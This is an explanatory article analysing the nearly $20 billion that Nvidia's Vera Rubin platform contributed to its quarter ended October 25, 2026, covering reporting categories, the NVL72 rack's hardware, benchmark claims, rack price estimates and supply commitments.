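# Vera Rubin's $20 billion contribution to Nvidia's November 2026 quarterly revenue

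## What Nvidia reported and what the $20 billion measures

Vera Rubin is Nvidia's computing platform for data centers. It combines a general-purpose processor (CPU) called Vera, a graphics processor (GPU) called Rubin, and matching network chips. GPUs carry out many calculations in parallel, and they do most of the computation in training AI models and in running them for users (inference). Nvidia launched the platform as the NVL72, a rack-sized computer in which 72 GPUs work as one machine, and shipped the first racks for revenue in August 2026.

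Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform brought in nearly $20 billion in the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, its first quarter of volume shipments. Nvidia's total revenue was $115.8 billion, a little over twice that of a year earlier. Blackwell, the preceding generation of Nvidia GPUs, was still selling strongly.

The $20 billion figure is less precise than the $115.8 billion. Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, gave it as a round number on a call with investors, in a sentence that did not define what counts as Vera Rubin revenue.

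### Nvidia's calendar and reporting categories

Nvidia started out making graphics chips for video games, but most of its revenue now comes from data centers. Blackwood (2026), in *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion*, put their share of the quarter's sales at about 93%. Nvidia's Data Center revenue includes computing products, such as GPUs and complete racks, and the networking equipment that links them.

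Nvidia's financial year ends on the last Sunday in January and is numbered by the calendar year in which it ends. Fiscal 2027 therefore covers most of 2026, and its third quarter ran from July 27 to October 25. Most financial coverage calls this quarter "Q3 FY27", but TechPowerUp's repost of Nvidia's press release, *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion* (2026), uses the calendar year in its title. Nvidia expects fourth-quarter revenue of $130.0 billion, plus or minus 3%. The midpoint is 12% above the third quarter's total but only about 4% above it per week, because the fourth quarter will have fourteen weeks instead of thirteen.

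Nvidia divides its Data Center revenue by type of customer. Hyperscale covers the largest cloud and internet companies, including Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta (Fortune, 2026). All other data-center customers fall under AI Clouds, Industrial and Enterprise, which Kress described in August as "sovereign, regional NeoClouds, enterprise edge and air-gap data centers". These are national computing projects, companies such as CoreWeave and Nebius that mainly rent out AI computing (AI clouds, or neoclouds), ordinary businesses, and sites with no connection to outside networks. Nvidia reports sales outside the data center, including games hardware, under Edge Computing.

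| Category | Revenue, quarter ended October 25, 2026 (reported) | Share of total (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| Total | $115.8 billion | 100% |
| Data Center | $107.6 billion | 92.9% |
| Data Center: Hyperscale | $60.1 billion | 51.9% |
| Data Center: AI Clouds, Industrial and Enterprise | $47.5 billion | 41.0% |
| Edge Computing | $8.2 billion | 7.1% |

The total and the Data Center figure come from NVIDIA's results release of November 17, 2026. The finer split comes from secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of the company's filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Software wrote that summary, but its figures add up to the totals in the release and, allowing for rounding, match the $60 billion and $47 billion that Kress gave on the call. Both groups of data-center customers bought more than in the previous quarter, when S&P Global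 (2026) puts their purchases at $48.7 billion and $40.3 billion.

These categories group sales by buyer, and the buyer is often not the user. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gets Nvidia computing capacity through cloud providers, according to the release. When a cloud provider buys a rack and rents it to Anthropic, the sale counts in the provider's category.

The categories also don't distinguish one generation of hardware from another. In the third quarter, both Data Center categories combined Vera Rubin sales with Blackwell sales, and the figures in the table can't be used to separate them. (Blackwood notes that Nvidia also doesn't report training and inference revenue separately.) Anyone who wants to know Vera Rubin's revenue has to rely on what Nvidia's management chose to disclose.

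### From the August forecast to the November figure

Management first gave a figure for the quarter in late August 2026, when Nvidia presented its second-quarter results. Kress told analysts that she saw Vera Rubin making up "about 20% of data center revenue in Q3". The press paired this percentage with a dollar amount, an outside calculation that Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia expects to sell $20 billion of Vera Rubin systems in Q3* sets out.

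The working has three steps. Nvidia had forecast total revenue of about $108 billion for the quarter. Data centers had recently supplied around 92% of its sales, which implied Data Center revenue of $99.36 billion. One fifth of that is Vera Rubin's expected part:

$108 billion × 0.92 × 0.20 = $19.872 billion

All the inputs are round numbers, so the last digits of the result aren't meaningful. Using the 92.9% share that data centers reached in the third quarter, the same calculation gives $20.1 billion. Either way, a reader in August could reasonably have understood Kress to be forecasting about $20 billion, provided total revenue matched Nvidia's expectations.

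Kress, by then also interim chief executive after Jensen Huang's resignation, reported the result on November 17. She told investors that the Rubin platform contributed nearly $20 billion of revenue in its first quarter of volume shipments, according to 东方财富网's *英伟达财报电话会* (2026), an abridged, AI-assisted Chinese translation of the call on the financial portal also known as Eastmoney. English-language coverage gave the same amount, though some of it dropped the "nearly", as in the headline of Shilov (2026), *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*.

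Omitting "nearly" from "nearly $20 billion" matters a little, because the phrase could describe $19.9 billion or $19.5 billion equally well. Kress also rounded other figures on the call, giving total revenue as $116 billion and Data Center revenue as $108 billion. The $20 billion is therefore best treated as a ceiling, which means Vera Rubin made up at most 18.6% of Data Center revenue (20 ÷ 107.6) and at most 17.3% of Nvidia's total (20 ÷ 115.8). If the true amount were $19.5 billion, the shares would be 18.1% and 16.8%. All four percentages are calculated from rounded figures.

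Vera Rubin revenue was close to the $20 billion forecast in August, but its share of Data Center revenue was under 19%, below the fifth that Kress had forecast, because Nvidia's other sales were higher than expected. Total revenue beat the $108 billion forecast by $7.8 billion, and Data Center revenue was about $8.2 billion, or roughly 8%, above the level that Tom's Hardware had assumed. Vera Rubin would have needed to bring in $21.5 billion to reach 20% of actual Data Center revenue.

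The August figures implied about $79.5 billion of data-center sales from products other than Vera Rubin, and the November figures imply at least $87.6 billion. Practically all of the surprise therefore came from older or separately counted products. Whether Vera Rubin's share missed the August forecast of "about" 20% depends on how loosely one reads "about". The shortfall of at least 1.4 percentage points is small for a product that had only just begun to ship, and it arose because the rest of the business did better than planned. Still, it would be wrong to report the 20% forecast as the November result.

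### A spoken figure

Nvidia publishes its quarterly results in several forms, and the $20 billion is much easier to find in some than in others. Nvidia reported only that the Vera Rubin NVL72 had shipped in the opening points of the press release. The Data Center highlights, which TechPowerUp reproduces, add that this was the fastest product ramp (the rise from first shipments to large-scale sales) in the company's history and name the customers where racks were running. Neither includes a dollar amount for Vera Rubin. The summary by secwatch.observer doesn't include one either, but it is only five points long, so the omission means little.

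Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, gave the figure in her prepared remarks on the call. Nvidia also publishes a written commentary by her and files a quarterly report, the Form 10-Q, with the SEC. Unless the figure appears in either document, it is best cited as Kress's spoken statement.

That is still good evidence. Executives of listed companies are legally liable for misleading statements to investors, written or spoken, and Nvidia would struggle to hide an invented figure of this size for long because its main customers publish their own spending. The weakness is that the figure's definition isn't fixed. Nvidia reports categories such as Hyperscale every quarter, so investors would notice if it changed their boundaries. It doesn't have to keep reporting a product figure from a speech. It can give the figure once, while the product is new and the growth impressive, then leave it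 out the next time or count a different set of products under the same name.

### Which products the figure covers

Kress used the word "platform", which Nvidia applies broadly. In the release, Nvidia describes Rubin HPC, a GPU for scientific computing that it introduced only during the quarter, as part of the Vera Rubin platform. Tom's Hardware also counted Vera CPUs, Rubin GPUs and BlueField-4 chips, which handle network and storage traffic, among the platform's components. On this reading, the $20 billion could include everything Nvidia sold from the new generation.

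Other passages in the release point to a narrower meaning. Describing Meta's plans, Nvidia lists Vera Rubin, Vera CPUs, Spectrum-X networking and BlueField-4 as separate items. In its account of a safety product for AI agents, Vera Rubin runs the models and Vera CPUs run the agents' other work. In both passages, "Vera Rubin" seems to mean the GPU system, and the CPU on its own is a separate product. Nvidia also claims in the release that the NVL72 rack is the fastest ramp in its history, and on the call Kress made that claim about the platform and its nearly $20 billion. If both statements refer to the same sales, the figure is mostly or wholly revenue from NVL72 systems.

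That seems the most likely reading, and under it the figure would include the chips that connect the GPUs inside a rack, since they are part of the rack. It is less clear whether the figure includes the switches and cables that connect one rack to another. Nvidia sells those under their own names, so they aren't strictly Vera Rubin products even when a customer orders them for Vera Rubin machines. It is just as unclear whether the figure includes Vera CPUs sold alone. Oracle's cloud business already offered them in the third quarter, and Nvidia named CoreWeave, Meta, Nscale and OpenAI among the companies building with them. Kress expects Nvidia's total CPU revenue to more than double in fiscal 2028, so the ambiguity will matter more in later quarters than it did in this one.

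Nvidia's Data Center revenue includes all of its data-center networking and every CPU it sells for data centers. If the $20 billion leaves out external networking and CPUs sold separately, the 18.6% figure understates how much of the quarter's business the new generation brought in.

The $20 billion is Nvidia's revenue, not the amount that final customers spent on Vera Rubin racks. Kress said in August that Nvidia had purchase orders from "every major hyperscaler, AI cloud, and system OEM". When an OEM, which builds servers under its own brand, buys Nvidia's parts and assembles the rack, Nvidia's revenue is what the OEM pays for the parts. The final customer pays more, because the price also has to cover the OEM's own components, labor and profit. The $20 billion also cannot be converted directly into a number of racks. As Blackwood observes, Nvidia gave neither a shipment count nor an average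 selling price, so every published count of racks must rely on an estimate of at least one of them.

The $20 billion is also revenue, not profit. Nvidia reported a company-wide gross margin of 74.8%, which is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of the products sold. That average covers both mature products and Vera Rubin, which was in its first months of production, so applying it to the $20 billion would only produce a guess at Vera Rubin's gross profit.

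### When Nvidia books a sale

Under the US accounting standard ASC 606, a company records revenue when control of a product passes to the customer. Signs that control has passed include the seller's right to payment and the customer's legal title, physical possession, acceptance of the product, and exposure to the risks and rewards of ownership. No single sign is decisive, and the timing depends heavily on the contract. For hardware, control usually passes at shipment or delivery, though payment and installation may come later.

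The orders that Kress mentioned in August therefore became revenue only as Nvidia handed over the goods. Nvidia generally does not have to wait until a machine is in use to record the sale. It can record a sale of parts when a server manufacturer takes control of them, even if the finished rack leaves the factory weeks later, and a sale of a rack when a cloud company takes delivery, even if the hall where it stands still lacks power or cooling. But if a contract makes payment depend on a demanding acceptance test, Nvidia may have to delay recording revenue from a rack that the customer already has.

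The length of the gap for Vera Rubin is partly known. *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (Kerravala, 2026) reports that hyperscalers brought the platform into production, meaning regular service, in about a month, half the time they needed for Grace Blackwell, the previous generation's version with Nvidia's Grace CPUs. A month is quick for machines this complex, but it is still a third of a quarter.

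If Vera Rubin shipments began on August 1, the earliest date consistent with an August start, and continued at an even rate for the 86 days to October 25, and if every rack took 30 days to go from sale to service, about 35% of the quarter's Vera Rubin revenue would have come from racks not yet in service when the quarter closed. New products do not ship at an even rate, however, and if shipments climbed steadily from zero, the share would be about 58%, since 1 − (56 ÷ 86)² ≈ 0.58. A later start in August would raise both percentages. They illustrate the possible scale and are not estimates of what happened, because the 30 days is an approximate figure for hyperscalers alone, and other customers may have been faster or slower. Still, it would be unsafe to assume that $20 billion worth of Vera Rubin machines were in service on October 25.

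Nvidia has some reason to keep the gap short. According to 东方财富网's summary of the call, the company decides who gets scarce supply by looking first at whether a customer's site is ready and its funding is in place. This should reduce the number of racks that sit idle after delivery, but installation and testing will still take weeks.

There is less direct evidence of running machines than of revenue. Nvidia's release names CoreWeave, Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure, Oracle Cloud Infrastructure and Nebius as partners with Vera Rubin racks in operation, and describes those at SpaceXSI as coming online soon. Oracle and Google had also made Vera Rubin systems generally available to their cloud customers, which they could hardly have done without working machines. But Nvidia did not say how many racks each partner was running, so the number could be a handful or thousands. It also published the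 list on November 17, more than three weeks after the quarter closed, so some of the racks may have been switched on in November.

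## The Vera Rubin NVL72 rack

The NVL72 is the only Vera Rubin configuration that Nvidia named as shipped in its third-quarter results, and it probably accounts for most or all of the nearly $20 billion. Each rack holds 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 Vera CPUs. It is about the size of a tall filing cabinet and weighs 4,000 pounds, according to *媒体实探英伟达Rubin*, 鲍's Chinese summary of reporting by the technology news site The Information.

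The chips sit in flat trays that slide into the rack. Each compute tray carries two "superchips" and the network chips it needs, according to Nvidia's description, which the IT services company WWT reproduces. A superchip is two GPUs joined to one CPU, so the rack's 72 GPUs fill 18 compute trays. Nine more trays hold the switches that link the GPUs, according to *NVIDIA Vera Rubin*, a guide by the cloud provider CUDO Compute.

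### What each part does

A large language model consists of billions of numbers, called weights, and processes text in short pieces called tokens. During training, the GPUs run enormous amounts of text through the model, compare its predictions with the real text, and adjust the weights to reduce the error. Nearly all of this is multiplication and addition, so training speed depends mainly on how fast the GPUs can calculate. NVIDIA's product page lists a Rubin GPU at 35 petaflops (35 quadrillion operations a second) for training in NVFP4, a format that stores each number in four bits.

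When a user sends a request, the GPUs first process the whole prompt at once, which again depends on calculating speed. They then write the answer one token at a time. For each token, they fetch the relevant weights and the stored results for all the earlier text (the KV cache) from memory, and the calculating units spend much of this stage waiting for data. Each Rubin GPU has 288 gigabytes of HBM4, a high-bandwidth memory stacked beside the processor, which delivers 19.2 terabytes a second. At that speed, fetching 100 gigabytes takes about 5 milliseconds, compared with 12.5 for a Blackwell B200 GPU at 8 terabytes a second.

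The Vera CPUs run ordinary program code. According to the AI cloud company Lambda, they schedule the GPUs' work and manage the KV cache, which saves the GPUs time. Each CPU has up to 1.5 terabytes of its own memory, which is slower than HBM4 but much larger. When a conversation grows long, the system can move parts of the KV cache into this memory. *Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026), a technical guide from January, reports that the link between CPU and GPU is twice as fast as in the last Grace Blackwell racks. The CPUs also run the other software that an AI agent uses, such as a program it has just written.

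Most of the largest models don't fit on one GPU. The weights of a model with a trillion parameters take up about 500 gigabytes even in a four-bit format, so several GPUs have to split them and exchange results for every token. Vera Rubin's GPUs do this over NVLink 6, Nvidia's connection between GPUs, which carries 3 terabytes a second for each GPU and 216 for the whole rack. The exchange is heaviest in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many specialized sub-networks. These may be on any GPU in the rack, and Lambda notes that NVLink keeps this traffic off the slower network outside the rack.

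That outside network matters most in training, which can occupy many racks for weeks. ConnectX-9 adapters give each GPU 0.45 terabytes a second to the rest of the data center, about 15% of its NVLink bandwidth. Large jobs can still spread well across racks. Koparkar (2026) reports in *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts*, a post on Nvidia's blog, that going from 256 to 1,024 GPUs cut one training test from 16 minutes to about four. BlueField-4, a separate data-processing chip, takes over networking, storage, encryption and security tasks, according to Hashrate Index. It can also extend the KV cache into flash storage, which is even slower than the CPUs' memory.

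Liquid cools the entire rack. Nvidia specifies that the liquid may enter at up to 45°C, which is warm enough for outdoor air to carry the heat away in most climates without refrigeration. The investment research firm Bernstein put the rack's rated power at 220 kilowatts in a June 2026 report summarized by the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. A test that Koparkar describes supports this figure, since 32 Rubin GPUs and their supporting equipment used 100.9 kilowatts, which scales to 227 kilowatts for 72 GPUs.

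Power is also the main limit on how many racks a site can hold. Bernstein assumes that racks receive about 78% of a data center's electricity, enough for roughly 25,600 Rubin GPUs at a 100-megawatt site. Nvidia lists 40,000 for the same power, but that figure relies on its own data-center design and power management. Nvidia says these fit 40% more GPUs into a given power supply, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia doubles down on AI factories* (2026). Adding 40% to Bernstein's number gives about 35,900, so power management could explain most of the difference. A buyer without it should plan for far fewer than 40,000.

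### Comparison with Grace Blackwell

Nvidia has sold two versions of the Grace Blackwell NVL72, the GB200 and the later GB300, which has an improved GPU called Blackwell Ultra. The table compares Vera Rubin with the GB200. The Vera Rubin figures come from Nvidia's product page, and the Blackwell GPU figures come from CUDO Compute.

| | Vera Rubin NVL72 | Grace Blackwell NVL72 (GB200) | Ratio (calculated) |
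|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs per rack | 72 Rubin | 72 Blackwell | 1.0 |
| CPUs per rack | 36 Vera | 36 Grace | 1.0 |
| Four-bit calculation, per GPU | 35 petaflops | 10 petaflops | 3.5 |
| Eight-bit calculation, per GPU | 17.5 petaflops | 5 petaflops | 3.5 |
| Memory, per GPU | 288 GB | 192 GB | 1.5 |
| Memory bandwidth, per GPU | 19.2 TB/s | 8 TB/s | 2.4 |
| NVLink bandwidth, per GPU | 3.0 TB/s | 1.8 TB/s | 1.7 |

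Some sources give a larger gain in computing speed. vLLM (2026), an open-source project whose software runs AI models, puts it at five times the GB200. That ratio appears to come from dividing Nvidia's inference rating for Rubin, 50 petaflops, by Blackwell's 10. But the 50 is a "sparse" rating, which assumes that the chip can skip part of the arithmetic, while the 10 is a "dense" rating, which assumes it skips none. The 3.5 in the table is based on dense ratings for both chips.

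Many articles also give bandwidth figures that are now too high. The Nvidia specifications that Spheron, a GPU rental company, copied on August 16 listed 22 terabytes a second of memory bandwidth per GPU and 3.6 of NVLink bandwidth. Nvidia has since cut the first figure by 13% and the second by 17%, and raised the rack's outside network bandwidth from 28.8 to 32.4 terabytes a second. It probably made the cuts before the quarter ended, because the ratios that vLLM published on October 9 already match the lower numbers. CUDO Compute had warned that the first HBM4 memory might fall short of 22 terabytes a second. The lower memory bandwidth matters most when a model is writing its answer, because memory speed limits how fast it can do so.

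### The claim of ten times the output

On July 21, 2026, shortly before the first sales, Nvidia presented test results from CoreWeave, which had run the open model DeepSeek-R1 on an early Vera Rubin system. At equal power, the Vera Rubin NVL72 produced 800,000 tokens a second, compared with 80,000 for the GB200 NVL72. *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Enters The Stage With A Monstrous 10x Uplift* (Mujtaba, 2026) gave these figures as totals for a 150-megawatt site.

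However, the label on Nvidia's slide is "TPS/MW", meaning tokens per second per megawatt, and the arithmetic supports that reading. If 150 megawatts of Vera Rubin racks produced only 800,000 tokens a second in total, each GPU would produce about 16, even with every watt going to the racks. At 800,000 per megawatt, each GPU would produce about 2,400 tokens a second, which is plausible for a machine that serves many users at once. A 150-megawatt site would then produce 120 million tokens a second with Vera Rubin and 12 million with the GB200, though the ratio is the same on either reading. *Nvidia details AI rack strategy with Vera Rubin NVL72* (Hsiao, 2026) also reports the claim as ten times the tokens per megawatt.

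The size of Vera Rubin's lead depends on when the GB200 baseline was measured. SiliconANGLE reports that CoreWeave also raised the GB200's throughput per megawatt more than fourfold in three months through software changes alone. If the 80,000 figure predates those changes, Vera Rubin's lead over an up-to-date GB200 would be closer to 2.5 times. If the figure already includes them, the tenfold lead stands, although later software will probably speed up both machines.

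Nvidia similarly claims on its product page up to ten times the tokens per megawatt of the GB200. It gives more of the settings: the model Kimi-K2-Thinking, with about 32,000 tokens of input and 8,000 of output. Nvidia says the performance is subject to change. CoreWeave's test used a different model, so the two results don't directly confirm each other.

*Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (Koparkar, 2026) later reported Nvidia's own tests of AI agents that write code. In October, vLLM published early measurements in a post written with Nvidia and two other companies. In November, Nvidia released its scores in MLPerf, a set of speed tests run under the rules of the industry consortium MLCommons.

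| Published in 2026 | Test | Baseline | Vera Rubin's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | DeepSeek-R1, from CoreWeave | GB200 | 10 times per megawatt |
| August | Agents writing code, from Nvidia | GB300 | Up to 30 times per megawatt |
| October | AgentX, from vLLM | GB200 | 7.8 times per GPU |
| November | MLPerf Training, from Koparkar | GB300 | Up to 2 times per GPU |
| November | MLPerf Endpoints with Kimi K3, from Koparkar | GB300 | 11 times per kilowatt (calculated) |

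None of these repeats the July test. MLPerf comes closest to independent evidence, since MLCommons sets the rules and reviews the results, but the companies run the tests themselves. When Nvidia published the Kimi K3 comparison, MLCommons had verified only the GB300 half, and Vera Rubin's half was provisional. Schilling (2026) reported in *MLPerf Inference v6.1* that Vera Rubin first appeared in MLPerf's inference tests in September. vLLM reports a gain in those tests of up to 3.7 times over the GB300 for models that handle images as well as text.

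The gains range from 2 to 30 times partly because some are measured per GPU and others per watt. A Rubin GPU uses more electricity than a Blackwell GPU, so its gain is smaller per watt. The larger reason is that training and inference (answering users) stress the hardware differently. Training keeps the calculating units busy on any machine, and its gain of up to two times over the GB300 is modest compared with the raw specifications. In inference, the operator chooses how quickly each user gets an answer, and that choice can change the gain enormously.

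In the Kimi K3 test, Nvidia compared the two machines at settings where each user received at least 50 tokens a second. A GPU can fetch a set of weights once and use it to generate a token for each of many users, so serving many users at once is efficient as long as each round finishes in time. A slower machine must serve fewer users per round to maintain the required speed. The GB300 system, with 48 GPUs, handled 48 requests at once and produced 2,210 tokens a second. The Vera Rubin system, with 32 GPUs, handled 1,024 requests at once and produced 41,414 tokens a second, which is 28 times as much per GPU and 11 times as much per kilowatt.

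At a lower speed requirement, the GB300 could have served more users, and the ratio would probably have been smaller. Vera Rubin was also slower to start responding, with a 90th-percentile wait of 4.7 seconds for the first token, compared with 2.3 seconds for the GB300. A tenfold gain is therefore credible for services that need fast answers from very large models, a market Nvidia's customers care about, but not for all the work a data center does.

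### Other configurations and separate CPU sales

Nvidia's product page groups five racks under the Vera Rubin name: the NVL72, a rack of Vera CPUs alone, the Groq 3 LPX rack of inference chips, the BlueField-4 STX storage rack and the Spectrum-6 SPX rack of network switches. Customers can combine them, and Nvidia projects that adding LPX racks to the NVL72 would give up to 35 times the throughput per megawatt on trillion-parameter models.

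Nvidia also offers smaller systems. The datasheet distributed by the hardware supplier PNY lists two eight-GPU servers, the HGX Rubin NVL8 and the HGX Vera Rubin NVL8. Judging by their names, the HGX Vera Rubin comes with Nvidia's CPUs and the HGX Rubin uses another company's. An eight-GPU server suits buyers who don't need a 220-kilowatt rack. For scientific computing, Nvidia offers the NVL4, with four GPUs and two CPUs.

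Evidence of delivery by October 25 is strong only for the NVL72 and Vera CPUs. CoreWeave had the NVL72 available in its cloud by October 1, according to *CoreWeave brings Nvidia Vera Rubin, AI tools to its cloud services* (Patrizio, 2026). Oracle already offered Vera CPUs in its cloud, so it must have received some. Nvidia only introduced the Rubin HPC GPU and a Vera CPU rack for scientific computing during the quarter. Nvidia's catalog listed the eight-GPU servers, the NVL4, and the LPX, storage and network racks, which shows that the company was offering them but not that it had sold any. Kress gave one revenue figure for the platform and didn't split it by configuration.

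The CPUs have a market of their own because AI agents spend much of their time running code, searching files and calling other programs, none of which needs a GPU. Nvidia reported in July that Vera ran agent workloads 1.9 times as fast as x86 processors, the type Intel and AMD make, according to SiliconANGLE. Ian Buck, an Nvidia vice president, said the company had already shipped "hundreds of thousands" of servers with only Grace CPUs, according to *NVIDIA Aiming To Produce Up To 1000 Vera Racks Per Day* (Mujtaba, 2026).

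Mujtaba also reports that Nvidia was aiming for $20 billion of revenue from CPUs alone in the year. This target is different from the nearly $20 billion that Vera Rubin brought in during a single quarter.

Nvidia's list of companies building with Vera CPUs, which TechPowerUp reproduces, includes CoreWeave, Meta, Nebius, Nscale, OpenAI and Verda. Nvidia says they are joining Oracle, SpaceXSI and Amazon's cloud business, AWS. The list doesn't show how many CPUs each company bought or how many had arrived. Some of these companies also use NVL72 racks, which contain Vera CPUs, so being on the list doesn't by itself prove that a company bought CPUs separately.

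Bernstein's breakdown of the rack's cost assumes about $180,000 for the 36 CPUs, or $5,000 each without memory. At that price, Nvidia would have to sell 200,000 separate CPUs to earn $1 billion, or 5% of Vera Rubin's $20 billion. Including memory would raise the price several times over, so Nvidia would need to sell far fewer. Separate CPU sales could have added to the quarter's revenue, but they are unlikely to have made up a large part of the $20 billion, even if Kress counted them.

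### The price of a rack and a rough count

The most detailed outside estimate of a rack's price is Bernstein's. On June 8, 2026, its analyst Stacy Rasgon and colleagues estimated that one NVL72 costs about $9.1 million, after adding up its parts:

- The 72 GPUs come to $3.96 million, at about $55,000 each.
- Memory and storage come to about $3.2 million, including $1.09 million for the GPUs' HBM4, $0.8 million for the CPUs' memory and $1.28 million for storage drives.
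- Networking, cooling and power equipment come to about $2 million.

With the CPUs, these rounded amounts add up to slightly more than the total.

Bernstein dismissed the widely reported price of about $8 million as based on outdated memory prices. Its own estimate of $9.1 million includes $1.09 million for HBM4, which matches the price of about $53 per gigabyte that it expected by 2027, when it thought Nvidia would be shipping Vera Rubin in large numbers. HBM4 cost about $16.60 per gigabyte in June. At that price, the same memory would cost about $344,000 and the rack roughly $8.3 million. The $9.1 million estimate is therefore probably too high for racks sold between August and October 2026, unless Nvidia passed on the expected increases early.

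Other estimates are lower. MPAK (2026), in *ИИ-стойка Nvidia Rubin Ultra будет стоить около 21 млн долларов*, reported analysts' estimates in July of about $6 million to $9 million for a Rubin rack and about $4 million for a Blackwell Ultra rack. Later that month, a buyer told The Information that a Vera Rubin rack cost $7 million to $8 million, against about $5 million for a GB300, according to 鲍. The buyer is anonymous and may have negotiated a special price, but the buyer's figure is the only one of the three from someone paying for the machines.

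By the buyer's figures, a Vera Rubin rack costs 40% to 60% more than a Blackwell rack. The cost of a data center rose less, because each Vera Rubin rack uses more power and a site with the same power capacity therefore holds fewer of them. Bernstein estimates that a one-gigawatt site costs about $47.3 billion in total with Vera Rubin, 17% more than with Blackwell.

Dividing the quarter's revenue by the highest and lowest of these prices gives a range for the number of racks:

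$20 billion ÷ $9.1 million ≈ 2,200 racks, or about 158,000 GPUs

$20 billion ÷ $6 million ≈ 3,300 racks, or about 240,000 GPUs

At the buyer's price of $7 million to $8 million per rack, $20 billion in revenue equals about 2,500 to 2,860 racks, which falls between the other estimates. Bernstein estimates that a one-gigawatt data center holds about 3,557 racks, so the full range of estimates would fill 0.6 to 0.9 gigawatts of data centers.

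The range is accurate only to an order of magnitude. The prices are for finished racks, so they include money that never reaches Nvidia. If Nvidia sold only the GPUs with their memory, the CPUs and the NVLink switches, it would earn about $5.5 million per rack on Bernstein's component prices, and $20 billion would correspond to about 3,650 racks. Any revenue from separate CPUs or network equipment would lower the count, because that money didn't come from racks. Large customers may also pay less than small ones, and memory costs were rising quickly enough that the price of a rack may have changed between June and October. The evidence supports a count in the low thousands of racks and roughly 150,000 to 260,000 GPUs, with no good reason to prefer any number within that range.

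## Production, supply contracts and cost

Nvidia had at most 86 days between its first Vera Rubin sales in August and the end of the quarter on October 25. Nearly $20 billion in that time is about $1.6 billion a week, or 200 to 230 racks at the $7 million to $8 million per rack that one buyer reported. Nvidia could reach this rate quickly because its suppliers had been making the parts since spring.

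### Test racks in June, sales in August

According to Tom's Hardware, production of Vera Rubin components rose in spring 2026, and the first revenue shipments of complete racks came in August. But two cloud companies already had racks in June. Mahesh Thiagarajan, an executive vice president at Oracle Cloud Infrastructure, posted pictures of an NVL72 on June 10, and a week later CoreWeave showed workers unloading one from a truck. Mujtaba (2026) reported both deliveries in *The World's Top Cloud Providers Are Now Getting NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72*.

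The dates don't conflict, because the June racks were early units for validation, in which a customer checks that a new machine works with the customer's power supply, cooling, network and software before installing large numbers of them. CoreWeave, for example, used its rack to test the software that controls its liquid cooling and manages its racks. Whether Nvidia charged for these machines hardly matters here, because two racks would have cost about $16 million at the buyer's higher price, and any sale in June would have counted in the second quarter, which ended on July 26.

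| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| Spring | Nvidia raises production of Vera CPUs, Rubin GPUs and BlueField-4 chips |
| May | Nvidia sends the first Vera CPUs to AI companies |
| June 10 | Oracle shows an NVL72 rack for validation testing |
| June 17 | CoreWeave announces that it has started up and validated a rack |
| August | Nvidia makes its first revenue shipments of complete racks |
| October 1 | CoreWeave has the NVL72 available in its cloud by this date |
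| October 25 | Nvidia's third quarter ends |

The early tests probably also helped cloud companies deploy the production racks. The companies had two months to find problems in their own buildings and software before the racks arrived, which may be part of the reason hyperscalers needed only about a month to bring Vera Rubin into service.

### From wafer to finished rack

The chips in a Vera Rubin rack start as silicon wafers at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's most advanced chips. 东方财富网 lists TSMC among Nvidia's core suppliers. TSMC builds the circuits layer by layer, and such a wafer typically spends three months or more in the factory. Meanwhile, memory manufacturers produce the high-bandwidth memory (HBM4) by stacking thin memory chips and connecting them vertically. Only SK hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory in large quantities.

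The next step, advanced packaging, joins the processor to its memory. For each Rubin GPU, the packaging plant places two large processor chips and eight stacks of HBM4 side by side on a layer of very fine wiring. It then mounts them on a substrate, a small multilayered board that carries power and signals. One faulty memory stack can ruin a package with two good processor chips, so manufacturers test the parts before assembly and the package afterwards. The 150,000 to 260,000 GPUs estimated from the quarter's revenue would have needed between 1.2 million and 2.1 million memory stacks.

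Contract manufacturers then mount the packages on circuit boards, build the boards into trays and fit the trays into racks. Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron did much of this work for Grace Blackwell. Before a rack leaves the factory, the manufacturer has to check it for coolant leaks and bad connections, and run it under load.

These lead times meant Nvidia had to commit to production well before it made sales. If fabrication takes three months and packaging, assembly and testing take another two, wafer production for the last racks sold in October began in late May. By this rough calculation, Nvidia had to order nearly all the silicon for the quarter before Oracle and CoreWeave showed their test racks in June. A serious fault found during validation could therefore have left it with billions of dollars' worth of parts that needed rework.

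Nvidia's November release, which TechPowerUp reproduces, names six companies with which it plans to expand manufacturing:

- Ibiden, Unimicron and Samsung Electro-Mechanics, which make substrates
- Amkor and Siliconware Precision Industries, which package and test chips
- King Yuan Electronics, which tests chips

However, the new capacity came too late for the quarter. Uko (2026), in *Nvidia is bankrolling AI accelerator supply chain buildout to reserve production capacity*, describes billion-dollar deals with six major suppliers and expects the extra output between 2027 and 2028. The deals show where Nvidia expects to need more capacity in those years, but are weaker evidence of what held it back in August and September.

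Nvidia did not say which step limited Vera Rubin's output. Memory is the most likely constraint, because the whole industry was short of it. Morales (2026), in *Micron projects tightening RAM shortages through 2028 as it generates record profit*, reports that Micron could not foresee when supply would catch up with demand. But a shortage can raise the price a large buyer pays without reducing the quantity it receives, and Nvidia had reserved much of its supply in advance. Kress told investors that demand for CPUs to run AI agents far exceeded supply, according to 东方财富网. That could have limited separate sales of Vera CPUs more than sales of racks, which need only one CPU for every two GPUs.

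The evidence is stronger that supply in general was tight. Kress cited additional supply when she raised Nvidia's growth forecast for fiscal 2028 from 70% to about 75%, which implies that Nvidia could sell more if it could build more. Customers' readiness also limited sales, since Nvidia gave priority to buyers whose buildings and funding were ready.

### The $390 billion of supply commitments

At the end of the third quarter, Nvidia had promised its suppliers $390 billion for future goods and capacity, up from $279 billion three months earlier, according to secwatch.observer. The $111 billion (40%) increase is more than five times Vera Rubin's revenue in the quarter.

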